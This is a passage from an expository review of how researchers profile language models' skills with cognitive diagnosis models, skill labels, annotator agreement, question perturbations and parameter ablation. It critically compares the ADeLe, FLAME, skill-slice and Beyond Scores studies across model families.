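*The effects of Q-Matrix misspecification on parameter estimates and classification accuracy* (Rupp and Templin, 2008) examines what such errors do to DINA. If the table leaves out a competency that an item needs, the estimated slip rate is too high, because test-takers who seem to have every competency needed often get the item wrong. If the table adds a competency that the item doesn't need, the estimated guess rate is too high, because test-takers who seem to lack a needed competency often get it right. An unusually high slip or guess rate can mean that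 a label is wrong, but it can also mean that test-takers make careless mistakes on the item or can guess it easily.

Oka and Okada changed entries in the Q-matrix at random and measured how much this damaged the profiles. The table gives their results for DINA with 20 questions, using maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit the model.

| Wrong entries | Single competencies right | Whole profiles right |
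|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 86% |
| 10% | 94% | 77% |
| 20% | 88% | 58% |

These were good questions, with slip and guess rates below 15%. With rates between 25% and 40%, the method got only 23% of whole profiles right even when the Q-matrix had no errors. Real labelling errors are probably also less random than these, because an annotator who overlooks counting in one question will probably overlook it in similar ones.

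The answers can help correct the table. In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) fitted DINA to the results of 2,765 language models on 903 difficult mathematics problems. They first assigned each problem one of 28 skills by grouping problems with similar text and solutions. Their method then changed a problem's labels when the models' answers gave strong enough evidence against them.

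One problem asks for the shortest distance between a curve and a point. It originally had a label for the range of functions, and the method added one for solving equations, which the solution requires. The method also removed the label for complex numbers from another problem, where they appear in the solution but aren't needed to get the answer. These changes seem sensible, but labels could stop matching their names, because the method adds "solving equations" wherever that improves the fit, even if the problem doesn't require solving an equation.

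The fitted slip rates average about one half, so a model with every skill that a problem needs would still get it wrong about half the time. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the problems, since the models solved only 26% of them on average. The high slip rates also mean that the 28 skills leave a lot unexplained. In their simulations with 30 skills, 1,000 items and slip and guess rates of 30%, the method classified 98% of individual skills correctly but only about 61% of whole profiles.

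### Thirty-five mathematical abilities

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed attempt to apply these ideas to mathematics, in *Beyond Scores*. They tested 41 language models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, on 748 questions from MMLU, 1,351 from its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and 500 from MATH500. They listed 35 abilities, of which 22 concern knowledge, such as polynomials or probability, and 13 concern thinking, such as breaking down a problem or finding errors.

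A language model produced most of the Q-matrix. It first named the abilities each question required, then arranged them in a hierarchy, which experts reviewed in full. Finally, it matched every question to the finished list. Experts checked a random 10% of the results from the first and last steps.

The labels are spread very unevenly across the abilities. "Synthesis and Evaluation" applies to between 59% and 66% of the questions in each set. "Procedure Execution", the ability to carry out computational steps accurately, applies to none of the 2,599 questions, although nearly all of them must involve some calculation. "Procedure Construction" has no questions either, and four other abilities have five or fewer. The models' answers therefore can't have affected two of the 35 scores, and four more are based on almost no data.

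To estimate the abilities, Zhang and colleagues adapted a neural network called NeuralCD. For each ability that a question needs, the method subtracts the question's difficulty from the model's ability and multiplies the result by a measure of how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. The network then uses these values to estimate the chance of a correct answer. None of its weights can be negative, so a higher ability never lowers the chance. The network learns from the data how abilities combine, whereas the formulas above assume that they add up or multiply.

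A method this flexible needs a lot of data. *From Scores to Skills* (2025) warns that such neural methods can overfit, or learn chance patterns in the data, when there are few test-takers and many abilities. Judging by its layer sizes, the network has about 400,000 weights, while the 41 models gave only 20,500 answers to the MATH500 questions.

Zhang and colleagues first compared each ability score with the models' accuracy on the questions that carry its label. The rank correlation was above 0.7 in at least two of the three sets for 18 of the 35 abilities, and in all three sets for nine. They call this evidence of validity, but it mainly shows that the network fits its data, because both numbers come from the same answers. Close agreement with accuracy on the labelled questions also isn't always desirable. In our counting and negation test, for example, a good method's score has to differ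 from the 67%.

Comparing scores across different sets of questions is a better test. For the 19 abilities with more than 10 questions in every set, the median correlation between sets was 0.66, and for 14 of them the correlation was above 0.5 in every comparison. The scores are fairly consistent, but the models differ so much in overall ability that this alone could explain much of the consistency.

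In the last test, Zhang and colleagues hid 10% of the questions in a set, estimated the abilities from the rest and predicted which of the hidden questions each model answered correctly. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
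| New questions from the same mathematics set | 0.80 to 0.89 |
| Questions from a different mathematics set | 0.77 to 0.86 |
| Physics, with 27 abilities | 0.79 |
| Computer science, with 12 abilities | 0.78 |
| Chemistry, with 58 abilities | 0.77 |

These figures are high for a method whose only information about a new question is its labels. It treats all new questions as equally difficult, so two questions with the same labels get the same prediction.

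Zhang and colleagues compared their method with predictions from a model's overall accuracy and from item response theory with a single ability. Both alternatives scored exactly 0.5, the only score they could get. They don't use the labels, so when all new questions are assigned equal difficulty, they give a model the same chance of answering each one correctly and can't rank any answer above another.

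The comparison shows that the labels contain useful information, but not that the 35-part profiles do. If most models do worse at calculus than arithmetic, a method could predict many answers from the labels alone, without using each model's particular strengths. Zhang and colleagues could have tested whether the profiles help by predicting one model's answers from another model's profile, after adjusting for the difference in their overall scores. If those predictions were as good as the ones from the model's own profile, the individual profiles would have added nothing.

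## What have the profiles shown about model families?

Most published profiles describe models that newer ones have replaced. The skill slices cover models from 2023 and 2024, ADeLe's main results end with models from around the start of 2025, and FLAME covers models available in early 2026. None of them includes a model released since the summer of 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which model to use today, but they are more useful for seeing how related models resemble each other and what tends to change with size or training.

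### Rivals with similar totals

In 2024, Moayeri and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose total scores were within 0.4 points of each other. On each skill slice, they compared one model's accuracy with the average of the other two.

| Model | Relatively strong | Relatively weak |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Math and science (18 points ahead on computing molar mass, a chemistry calculation) | Law (19 points behind on applying constitutional law) |
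| GPT-4o | Visual skills (16.7 points ahead on identifying traffic signals) | Math |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Understanding charts | Visual details and counting |

The entries for Claude come from a conference poster by Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues, *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Tradeoffs of Foundation Models*.

Visual skills feature heavily because 11 of the 12 benchmarks combine text with images. Some of the differences also show up in the models' scores on whole benchmarks, without any skill labels:

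| Benchmark | Questions | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC (charts) | 2,126 | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.7% |
| MathVista (math with images) | 1,000 | 56.1% | 48.6% | 50.7% |
| MMVP (images that models often misread) | 292 | 74.0% | 65.0% | 85.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (text only, many subjects) | 12,032 | 59.5% | 58.5% | 56.1% |

The first three rows are enough to show that Claude was good at charts, Gemini at math and GPT-4o at visual details. The labels add more on MMLU-Pro, where the three models' overall scores are within 3.4 points of each other and don't show Gemini's lead in science or its weakness in law.

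Moayeri and colleagues selected the largest gaps without correcting for the number of slices they had searched. Luck alone can produce a largest gap of 13 to 19 points this way, so the molar mass result is weak evidence by itself. Nearly all of Gemini's largest weaknesses concern law, and this pattern is more convincing than any single gap, although the law slices probably share many questions. They also found that slice scores calculated from the other questions helped them choose the best model for each question, which would not have worked if all the gaps had been luck.

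*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* compares later models from the same three companies. The table shows some of the larger differences on FLAME's machine-learning and corporate finance questions.

| Competency | Questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (the design behind most language models) | 20 | 95% | 90% | 100% |
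| Backpropagation (how a neural network learns from errors) | 19 | 89% | 84% | 58% |
| Automata and formal languages | 19 | 95% | 79% | 58% |
| Clustering (sorting data into groups) | 17 | 94% | 71% | 88% |
| Online learning (learning from data as they arrive) | 18 | 94% | 72% | 83% |
| Applying investment rules | 39 | 100% | 95% | 67% |
| Pricing assets by their risk | 35 | 86% | 91% | 94% |

GPT-5.4 answered every question about transformers correctly but only 11 of the 19 about backpropagation. Claude Opus 4.6 had more trouble with clustering and online learning. Each row has so few questions that one answer changes its score by about 3 to 6 points.

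As Zhou and colleagues point out, percentages like these aren't on a common scale, so it is safer to compare models within a row.

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best profile, but it also wrote the questions. It answered every question correctly on 27 of the 40 machine-learning competencies and scored more than 98% on that benchmark overall. That score is suspiciously high, because the specialist's check suggested that about 3% of the accepted answers are wrong, which would limit a perfect model to about 97%. Gemini may have repeated some of its own mistakes when it answered the questions. But the specialist's sample is small, and a true error rate of about 1% would be consistent with Gemini's score.

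Claude Opus 4.6 may have had an advantage too, because it checked the questions. GPT-5.4 had no part in making them, so some of its deficit may come from how FLAME's developers built the test. But even though Gemini wrote the questions, it got 13 of 19 right on debt and mortgages, while Opus and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini each got 16.

FLAME also provides a profile by Bloom level. GPT-5.4 got 84% of the machine-learning questions right at the "apply" level and 91% at the supposedly more demanding "create" level. Every question is multiple-choice, so even at the "create" level the model only had to choose an answer, and its higher score there doesn't show that it was better at creating than at applying.

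### From one release to the next

Moayeri and colleagues also compared each of their three models with its predecessor. They used only MMLU-Pro's questions for this, because Gemini 1.0 Pro couldn't process images.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by nearly 50 points over Claude 3 Opus on several law skills. OpenAI's largest gains were in law too, while Google's were in math and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro was no better than Gemini 1.0 Pro at understanding legal procedures. In every family, some skills improved more than twice as much as the average skill, and others didn't improve at all.

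A 50-point change on at least 100 questions is too large to be luck, since the standard error of a gap is at most about 7 points. But better legal reasoning may not account for all of it. All the law questions came from one benchmark, and the models were prompted to be concise and to answer multiple-choice questions with only a letter. If Claude 3 Opus often declined to answer legal questions, or answered them in the wrong format, it would have scored badly on law even if it knew the answers. Checking this would require reading its wrong answers.

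By August 2026, ADeLe ability scores were available for 21 models, and researchers plotted them against release date. They combined the 18 scales into 10 groups and, for each group, fitted a line through the models that had scored at least as high as every earlier one. The best scores rose in a roughly straight line in every group except attention and scanning, where the fit was poorer. Each additional level on the volume scale usually means that a task would take a person about ten times as long, so a straight line there means that the length of task a model can handle has grown exponentially.

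The researchers also added a human reference point, using 183 questions from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for 13- and 14-year-olds. To represent someone at about the top fifth of the age group, they imagined a student who answers every question that at least 20% of real students got right and misses all the others. The best models passed this student's level between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in all seven groups where the data allowed a comparison.

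The imagined student is probably better than a real student of the same rank. The 20% of students who solve one hard question aren't always the 20% who solve another, so a real student in the top fifth would miss some of these questions. Models may therefore have overtaken real students somewhat earlier than the comparison suggests.

Some model families are missing from the 21, most notably Claude. Adding them could only raise the record at any date, so the best scores may have been higher than the plots show. The trend also combines companies, so if OpenAI sets one record and DeepSeek the next, the line between them doesn't show how either family changed. The most recent points are the least certain, because the best models now have extrapolated scores above 5. All the questions are text-only, and the models had no tools such as a search engine.

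### Bigger models and reasoning models

Zhou and colleagues' preprint covers 15 models from three families. Two of the families come in several sizes, which allows comparisons within each. The table gives the share of ADeLe's 16,108 questions that each model answered correctly. "B" stands for billions of parameters.

| Family | Models and accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Babbage-002 10.2%, Davinci-002 15.7%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 41.4%, GPT-4o 71.3%, o1-mini 77.0%, o1 84.3% |
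| Meta's Llama | 1B 21.6%, 3B 37.8%, 11B 46.3%, 90B 64.5%, 405B 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5B 35.3%, 7B 55.5%, 14B 69.8%, 32B 74.8% |

The DeepSeek family began as Qwen models from Alibaba. DeepSeek trained them further on solutions written by its much larger model R1, a process called distillation. These models and OpenAI's two o1 models are "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering.

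The 32B DeepSeek model scored 6.5 points higher than the largest Llama model, which has almost 13 times as many parameters. The ability scores help explain the gap. Knowledge scores mostly followed size, with very large models scoring high and small and distilled ones lower. Reasoning models, including distilled ones with at least 7B parameters, did better on logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, finding relevant information and mind modelling. A small reasoning model can therefore beat a much larger ordinary one on a battery with many reasoning questions, even if it knows less.

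Spatial reasoning was an exception, because the small distilled models did poorly on it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it may need both a large model and reasoning at length.

The result for mind modelling surprised the researchers, since training to reason at length usually focuses on mathematics and code. They suggest that such training may help because social questions require a model to separate what is true from what each character thinks is true. In the question about Sally and the milk, a model that first writes down who was in the kitchen at each point is less likely to confuse the pantry with the fridge.

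The evidence on mind modelling is limited, however. A figure published by the ADeLe Team, which developed the scales, shows that of the 343 questions behind that score, 139 are at level 4 and only 13 at level 5. If a model gets half the questions at a level right, the standard error is about 4 percentage points at level 4 and 14 at level 5. The scores are therefore fairly informative about ordinary false beliefs (level 4), but not about complicated plots in which several people deceive each other (level 5). Zhou and colleagues also advise caution about this result.

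In the profiles, abilities rose only slightly between the two largest models in the Llama and DeepSeek families. Accuracy gains also slowed as the models grew. Each doubling in size added about 10 points between the 1B and 3B Llama models, but less than 2 between the 90B and 405B models. For the DeepSeek models, doubling from 7B to 14B added 14 points, while moving to the next larger model added about 4 points per doubling.

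Size may not be the only cause of this slowdown. The 405B model belongs to Llama 3.1 and the four smaller ones to Llama 3.2, so the last comparison also involves two different releases. The method may also contribute, because the invented point at level 20 holds down the strongest models' scores. Two families are too few to establish a general rule about size.

### Weaknesses that related models share

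FLAME's personal finance benchmark shows a weakness that a model family seems to share. The table shows how many questions each of six open models answered correctly. Google's Gemma models don't share the Qwen lineage.

| Model | Debt and mortgages (19) | Life insurance (18) | Diversified portfolios (19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0 | 0 | 15 |
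| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7 | 5 | 8 |

Together, the four Qwen and DeepSeek models answered one of 76 debt questions correctly. Random guessing would have gotten about 15 right. Yet all four did about twice as well as the Gemma models on questions about building a diversified portfolio.

Four related models are unlikely to have failed so badly by chance. The cause is probably something they share, and their Qwen origin is an obvious candidate.

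The table doesn't show what the shared cause is. FLAME's developers describe open models as weak on insurance and on questions that depend on one country's rules. The Qwen models' training data might, for example, have taught them a different convention for how often a mortgage charges interest, so that they kept choosing the same kind of wrong option. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models also tend to write long solutions. If the test limited answer length, they might have run out of space on long mortgage calculations before giving a final answer. Either explanation could produce a score below guessing, and reading the wrong answers would help to distinguish them.

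### What does a profile say about training?

A profile is only indirect evidence of what a developer taught its model. After finding large gains on law, Moayeri and colleagues suggest that legal skills may have been a recent priority for OpenAI and Anthropic. Their guess is reasonable, but they had too little information about the training to confirm it.

At least four changes could produce the same rise in a law score:

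- The developer added legal texts to the training data.
- The model became better at reading long, complicated questions of any kind.
- The model became more willing to answer legal questions, or better at following the required format.
- Some of the test questions, or close copies of them, entered the training data.

A profile can make some of these explanations less likely. For example, if the model improved on law but not on other long questions, better reading is a poor explanation. But comparing two finished products can't separate the effects of changes that happened together.

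ADeLe's result on reasoning models has the same problem. The DeepSeek models differ from the Llama models in their original training data and design as well as their reasoning training. Some of the DeepSeek models' strength in mathematics may come from the Qwen models that DeepSeek started with. Zhou and colleagues tested the models only after distillation. Testing the original Qwen models as well would have shown how much DeepSeek's further training changed the scores.

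The most direct way to find a cause is to vary the training deliberately. A researcher could take two copies of one model, train the first on legal texts and the second on the same amount of general text, and then give both copies the same labelled questions. Suppose the results were as follows:

| Slice | Before | After general text | After legal text | Effect of legal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
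| Law | 50% | 53% | 65% | +12 points |
| Long passages without law | 60% | 62% | 67% | +5 points |
| Chemistry | 50% | 54% | 53% | −1 point |

The copy trained on legal text scored 15 points higher on law than the original model, but the other copy shows that any extra training would have added 3 of those points. The second row suggests that the legal text also taught the model to handle long passages, which could account for part of the remaining 12. The labels help here by showing which other skills changed along with law.

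The researcher would need to repeat the experiment with different random starting points, because changing the starting point alone moved BERT's scores on QuAIL by 1 to 2 points. A 12-point effect that appeared every time would be hard to attribute to luck. The researcher would also need law questions that don't appear in the training texts, since the model might otherwise have memorized the answers.

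Researchers can also gather evidence with less computing by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of its training. EleutherAI's Pythia models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models come with checkpoints and public training data. Researchers could test every checkpoint on the same labelled questions and see when each score begins to rise. If scores on ordering events always rose before scores on causes, that would be consistent with the second skill building on the first, but it wouldn't prove it, because questions about causes might simply be harder and take longer to learn. To test the idea, researchers would have to train a model without the texts that teach the order of events and see whether its scores on causes fell too.

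The skill-slice, ADeLe and FLAME studies all tested finished models and didn't vary the training. Researchers can use the profiles to choose experiments, such as training a Qwen model on mortgage calculations, but not to predict the results. Retraining the largest models is very expensive, so researchers would probably work with small ones. An effect found in a small model might be weaker or absent in one with a hundred times as many parameters.

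## Does answering a question require the competency on its label?

A score on counting questions is good evidence about counting only if a model has to count to answer them and doesn't fail them for reasons unrelated to counting. One way to check is to see whether people agree on the labels. Researchers have also changed the questions, or the model itself, to see how the answers change.

### How closely do annotators agree?

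Zhou and colleagues compared the demand levels GPT-4o assigned to questions, which range from 0 to 5, with levels chosen by people. For each of their 18 scales, 50 questions were each rated by three people. The raters came from a group of five, all of whom co-wrote the paper.

They measured agreement with an index called r_WG, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread of random ones:

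> r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance of random ratings)

If raters chose among the six levels at random, the variance would be 2.92. Here are some examples:

| Three people's ratings | Variance | r_WG |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 3 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 2.33 | 0.20 |

Agreement among the raters averaged 0.83, and researchers usually consider 0.7 good. It ranged from 0.70, for knowledge of the social sciences and humanities, to 0.91, for three other scales. The raters blamed their disagreements on misread words, gaps in their knowledge, cultural differences and tiredness. They then discussed every question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled the rest by majority vote.

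GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting consensus ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 and averaged 0.86. These figures appear as Spearman correlations in the preprint's text, but as r_WG in its table and in the supplement to the *Nature* version.

An average r_WG of 0.86 still allows frequent disagreement. When two ratings differ by one level, r_WG is 0.83, so GPT-4o could average 0.86 while being one level off on four questions out of five, and one level is a meaningful difference on a six-level scale.

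The average also hides some large disagreements. The supplement by Zhou and colleagues shows how often each pair of human and GPT-4o levels occurred. The people put 13 questions at level 3 for everyday knowledge. GPT-4o agreed on six of them, and its ratings for the other seven included all five of the other levels. The people thought 22 questions required no knowledge of applied sciences such as medicine or law. GPT-4o rated ten of those above 0, including five at level 3 or higher.

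Much of the agreement concerns questions that clearly don't need the competency. For mind modelling, the people and GPT-4o both gave 27 of the roughly 50 questions a 0. Raters can easily agree that a chemistry question doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. r_WG gives full credit for such cases, whereas some other indices subtract the agreement expected by chance when both raters often use 0.

Other models also did fairly well as annotators. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.83, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.74. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't depend on GPT-4o. But language models learn from similar texts, so they may share some mistakes. People who hadn't worked on the project might also agree less than Zhou and colleagues did.

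GPT-4o took the test as well as rating it, so its own profile would be distorted if it misjudged the questions it couldn't answer. Zhou and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.06 between its disagreements with people and its wrong answers, but the correlations on single scales ranged from −0.35 to 0.38. With 50 questions per scale, about one of the 18 correlations would be beyond 0.28 in either direction by chance, but five were. The errors may therefore be linked on some scales, with positive and negative correlations cancelling out in the average.

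### Is "relevant" the same as "required"?

Moayeri and colleagues checked whether the skills GPT-4o listed for each question were relevant. They gave three other models questions, each with a list of skills, half of them GPT-4o's labels and half picked at random from other questions. The models judged 94.1% of GPT-4o's labels relevant. In a smaller check of 640 skills, people judged 95.7% relevant and agreed with the models 92.8% of the time.

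The random skills keep a checker from approving everything, but they are easy to reject. Any that were too similar in meaning to one of GPT-4o's skills were also excluded. For a question about musical notes, the list might contain "treble clef recognition" and "computing molar mass", and anyone can tell which one belongs without solving the problem. A harder test would include a plausible skill that the question doesn't need, such as naming the key of a piece when the question only asks for two notes.

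The checkers approved GPT-4o's labels about as often for questions it answered wrongly as for questions it answered correctly. Moayeri and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels are reliable even on hard questions. But the approval rates would also be similar if the checkers judged mostly by topic.

A skill may also be relevant to a question but unnecessary for answering it. "Spatial reasoning" is relevant to a question about which of two cities is further north, but a model may just remember the answer. The check also can't detect skills missing from the list. When Moayeri and colleagues had other models write their own lists, the lists agreed less than the models' judgments of relevance did. They argue that labels missing at random do no harm. But annotators probably overlook the most obvious skills, such as reading the question, more often than unusual ones.

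Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, set a somewhat harder task. They had a language model write 2,000 questions for each of ten abilities, then asked ten volunteers, mostly postgraduates and young researchers, to look at 50 questions each and choose each question's main ability from the full list. The volunteers chose the intended label 92.2% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The lowest figure for any single ability was 74%.

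However, these questions were unusually easy to label. The ones for analogical reasoning look like "Light is to dark as truth is to what?", so their form reveals the label. Questions written for other purposes are harder to label, and Boratko and colleagues' annotators disagreed about which kinds of reasoning theirs required. Alderson and Lukmani had found a similar problem with a reading test in *Cognition and Reading* (1989), where expert judges often disagreed about what the items measured.

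When annotators disagree about a label, at least one of them must be wrong or the label must be vague. But even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the label is right about a language model. Almost anyone would say that the question "Where does Sally think the milk is?" requires tracking a belief, yet the program described earlier gets it right by always answering with the first place in the passage. The annotators are correct about how a person would answer, but checking whether the label applies to a model requires looking at how the model gets its answers.

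In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a woman whose breast cancer has spread to her bones has back pain, and the question asks which of ten manual treatments would be most appropriate. Human raters and GPT-4o both put the question at level 5 for applied sciences, the highest level, but GPT-4o answered it correctly. Zhou and colleagues call such cases strange and suggest that either both ratings were wrong or something outside their scales affected the answer. GPT-4o might also have had the knowledge, since a high level makes success less likely but not impossible.

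### Taking away what the competency needs

A shortcut is a way of getting the right answer without the competency on the label. One way to find shortcuts is to remove the information that the competency depends on. If a question is supposed to require understanding word order, a system shouldn't be able to answer it after its words are shuffled.

Sugawara and colleagues developed this idea after their work on the 13 reading skills. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018), they applied simple rules to 12 sets of questions. One rule used only the first few words of the question, and another used only the sentence most similar to the question. Systems that did well overall did much worse on the questions these rules couldn't solve, so the easy questions had been raising their scores.

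In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2020), Sugawara and colleagues altered the passages in ten sets of questions. They linked each change to a skill:

| Change to the passage | Skill that should no longer be possible |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the words within each sentence | Understanding grammar |
| Keep only content words, such as nouns and verbs | Using words such as "not", "if" and "because" |
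| Shuffle the sentences | Following the order of the text |

On average, BERT kept 89.2% of its original score when given only the content words of the passages, and 78.5% when the words were shuffled. For example, if it had scored 80% on the original passages, it would have scored about 63% on the shuffled ones. Most of the questions that BERT could answer therefore didn't require grammar.

Shuffling the words of "Anne moved the milk to the pantry" might give "pantry Anne the moved milk the to". A system can still answer "Where did Anne move the milk?" because the pantry is the only place mentioned. If the shuffled sentence named both Anne and Sally, the system couldn't reliably work out who had moved something.

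These experiments have two weaknesses. The scores include lucky guesses, which can make a skill seem less necessary than it is. Shuffled text is also unlike anything the system saw in training, so the system's score may fall for reasons unrelated to the skill, making the skill seem more necessary than it is. A high score after the change is therefore more informative than a low one, because it shows that the system can answer the questions without the skill. The system may still have used the skill on the original text.

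Questions meant to combine several facts often have shortcuts too. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019), Min and colleagues examined HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions are supposed to require two Wikipedia articles. For example, a question might ask where a film's director was born, so that a reader has to find the director's name in one article and the birthplace in another. But if only one of the supplied articles is about a director, the reader can find the birthplace without knowing the director's name.

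Min and colleagues built a system that read each paragraph separately, so it couldn't combine facts from two of them. It did about as well as systems designed to combine facts, scoring 67 on a scale that gives partial credit for answers sharing words with the accepted one. People also answered over 80% of the questions without some of the paragraphs they were supposed to need.

All of this evidence concerns models from 2019 or earlier. Newer models may not use the same shortcuts, but they have new ones. For example, a large model can often answer a question about a famous director without reading any passage. Jiang and Zhai also cite a 2025 experiment by Chung and colleagues on ReClor and LogiQA2, two tests of logical reasoning. GPT-3.5, now an old model itself, scored higher when told to avoid logical reasoning. That is hard to explain if a correct answer requires logic, although a model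 doesn't always follow such an instruction.

### Asking the same thing in different words

Jiang and Zhai's test of ordering people in a line instead keeps all the necessary information and changes only the wording. A program writes new problems, so a model can't have memorized them. The program also writes a second version of each problem with the same answer. For example, it might change "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy", and it shuffles the statements and names again. A model that has learned to order people should get both versions right.

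The results for GPT-4.1 show why pairs are useful:

| Result on the two versions | 4 people in the line | 1,024 people in the line |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 97.0% | 56.8% |
| Only one right | 2.5% | 32.7% |
| Both wrong | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| Average accuracy | 98.3% | 73.1% |

With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 solved both versions of only 57% of the problems, and for a third its success depended on the wording. The average accuracy, which is the first row plus half of the second, doesn't show this dependence and suggests that GPT-4.1 can solve nearly three quarters of the problems.

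Across the 1,800 pairs, the new wording turned 278 of GPT-5-mini's right answers into wrong ones and 314 of its wrong answers into right ones. Comparing the total scores wouldn't have revealed this, because they were similar, at 70% for the original wording and 72% for the new one.

Giving the same answer twice doesn't show that a model has the competency either. With eight people in the line, Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers to 75.3% of the pairs. A model that said "yes" 85% of the time, whatever the problem, would match itself about as often (0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%). After correcting for this, Jiang and Zhai found that the model's agreement with itself, averaged over all lengths, was no better than chance.

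They also tested which changes lowered accuracy. Shuffling the statements and names changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Replacing every "in front of" statement with its "behind" equivalent lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's by a further 11.2. These models therefore struggled mostly with treating the two phrases as opposites, not with the order of the statements.

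Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that this test also has a shortcut. Every question is about the two people at the ends of the line, and each of them appears in only one statement. If Amy is one of them and her statement puts her in front of Bob, she must be at the front of the line. A model can answer from that statement alone and ignore the other 1,022.

A high score on the long lines therefore doesn't show that a model can link a thousand facts. The shortcut does make failures stronger evidence against a model, though, because the model only had to find and understand one statement.

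### Disabling part of the model

Kim and colleagues changed the model instead of the questions. If a benchmark requires arithmetic, damaging the parts of the model that do arithmetic should lower the model's score. They tested this on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using ten well-known benchmarks.

Their method has four steps:

1. Write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each of ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and long-term knowledge.
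2. Estimate how much each parameter matters for one ability, from how sensitive the model's errors on those questions are to that parameter.
3. Set the most important 1.024% of the parameters to zero. This applies only to the layers that process each word separately, because damaging the layers that connect words made the model incoherent.
4. Test the damaged model on the benchmarks and calculate an impact score for the ability.

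> impact score = (score before − score after) / (score before − score from guessing)

Suppose a model scores 75% on a four-option benchmark, where guessing would score 25%, and falls to 70% after the damage. It has lost 5 of its 50 points above chance, so the impact is 0.10.

The table shows some of the results for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B:

| Benchmark | Supposed to test | Ability with the largest impact | Impact of the ability closest to its purpose |
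|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Math word problems | Long-term knowledge, 0.091 | Quantitative reasoning, 0.060 |
| LogiQA | Logical reasoning | Temporal and commonsense reasoning, 0.033 each | Deductive reasoning, 0.019 |
| CommonsenseQA | Common sense | Inductive reasoning, 0.064 | Commonsense reasoning, 0.026 |
| Logical Deduction | Putting things in order | Quantitative reasoning, 0.069 | Deductive reasoning, 0.068 |

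Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks require a mixture of abilities and that names such as "math" or "logic" leave much of it out. That is plausible, since a word problem requires reading as well as arithmetic, but the evidence for any particular mixture is weak.

The differences between abilities are small, and setting 1% of almost any important parameters to zero would probably do some harm. To show that an ability matters, the researchers would need to compare the effect of disabling its parameters with the effect of disabling an equal number at random. Neither of the two checks they describe, the volunteers' labels and the comparison of different layers, provides this comparison. All ten sets of questions also have the same format, so the parameters that matter for "quantitative reasoning" may include many that simply help the model choose among four options.

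Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. In one table, disabling quantitative reasoning lowered the GSM8K score from 77.3% to 74.2%, which is an impact of 0.040, but the published impact is 0.060. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, disabling the recall of details from a passage lowered the score from 17.9% to 12.0%, which is an impact of 0.33, but the published figure is 0.088. The tables may come from different runs, but differences this large could change which ability ranks first.

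Kim and colleagues also argue that the three models have similar profiles, because the models average 0.64 on a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 and every comparison is above 0.5. But 0.5 is too low a standard, since under the published formula two profiles of ten random numbers between 0 and 1 would typically score above 0.8. The comparison therefore doesn't support the claim that the models rely on the same abilities.

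In one example from the paper, someone walks for five minutes in every hour at work and works eight hours a day for five days. The undamaged model correctly calculates that they walk for 200 minutes. A damaged model converts the working day to 480 minutes, multiplies by the five minutes of walking and then by the five days, and gets 12,000. Its multiplication is correct, but it has treated "every hour" as "every minute". A benchmark would record this as a failure in mathematics, although the mistake was in understanding the situation.

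### Do benchmarks test what their names suggest?

Zhou and colleagues used their demand levels to check the 20 benchmarks in their battery for two faults. A benchmark lacks specificity if it makes substantial demands on competencies it isn't supposed to test. It lacks sensitivity if its questions cover too few levels of the competency it is supposed to test, so it can't distinguish a fairly good model from a very good one.

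| Benchmark | Supposed to test | Problem found |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Considerable demands on most other scales |
| LiveBench Reasoning | Logical and spatial reasoning | Similar demands on other scales |
| TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA | Reasoning about time | Too narrow a range of demands |

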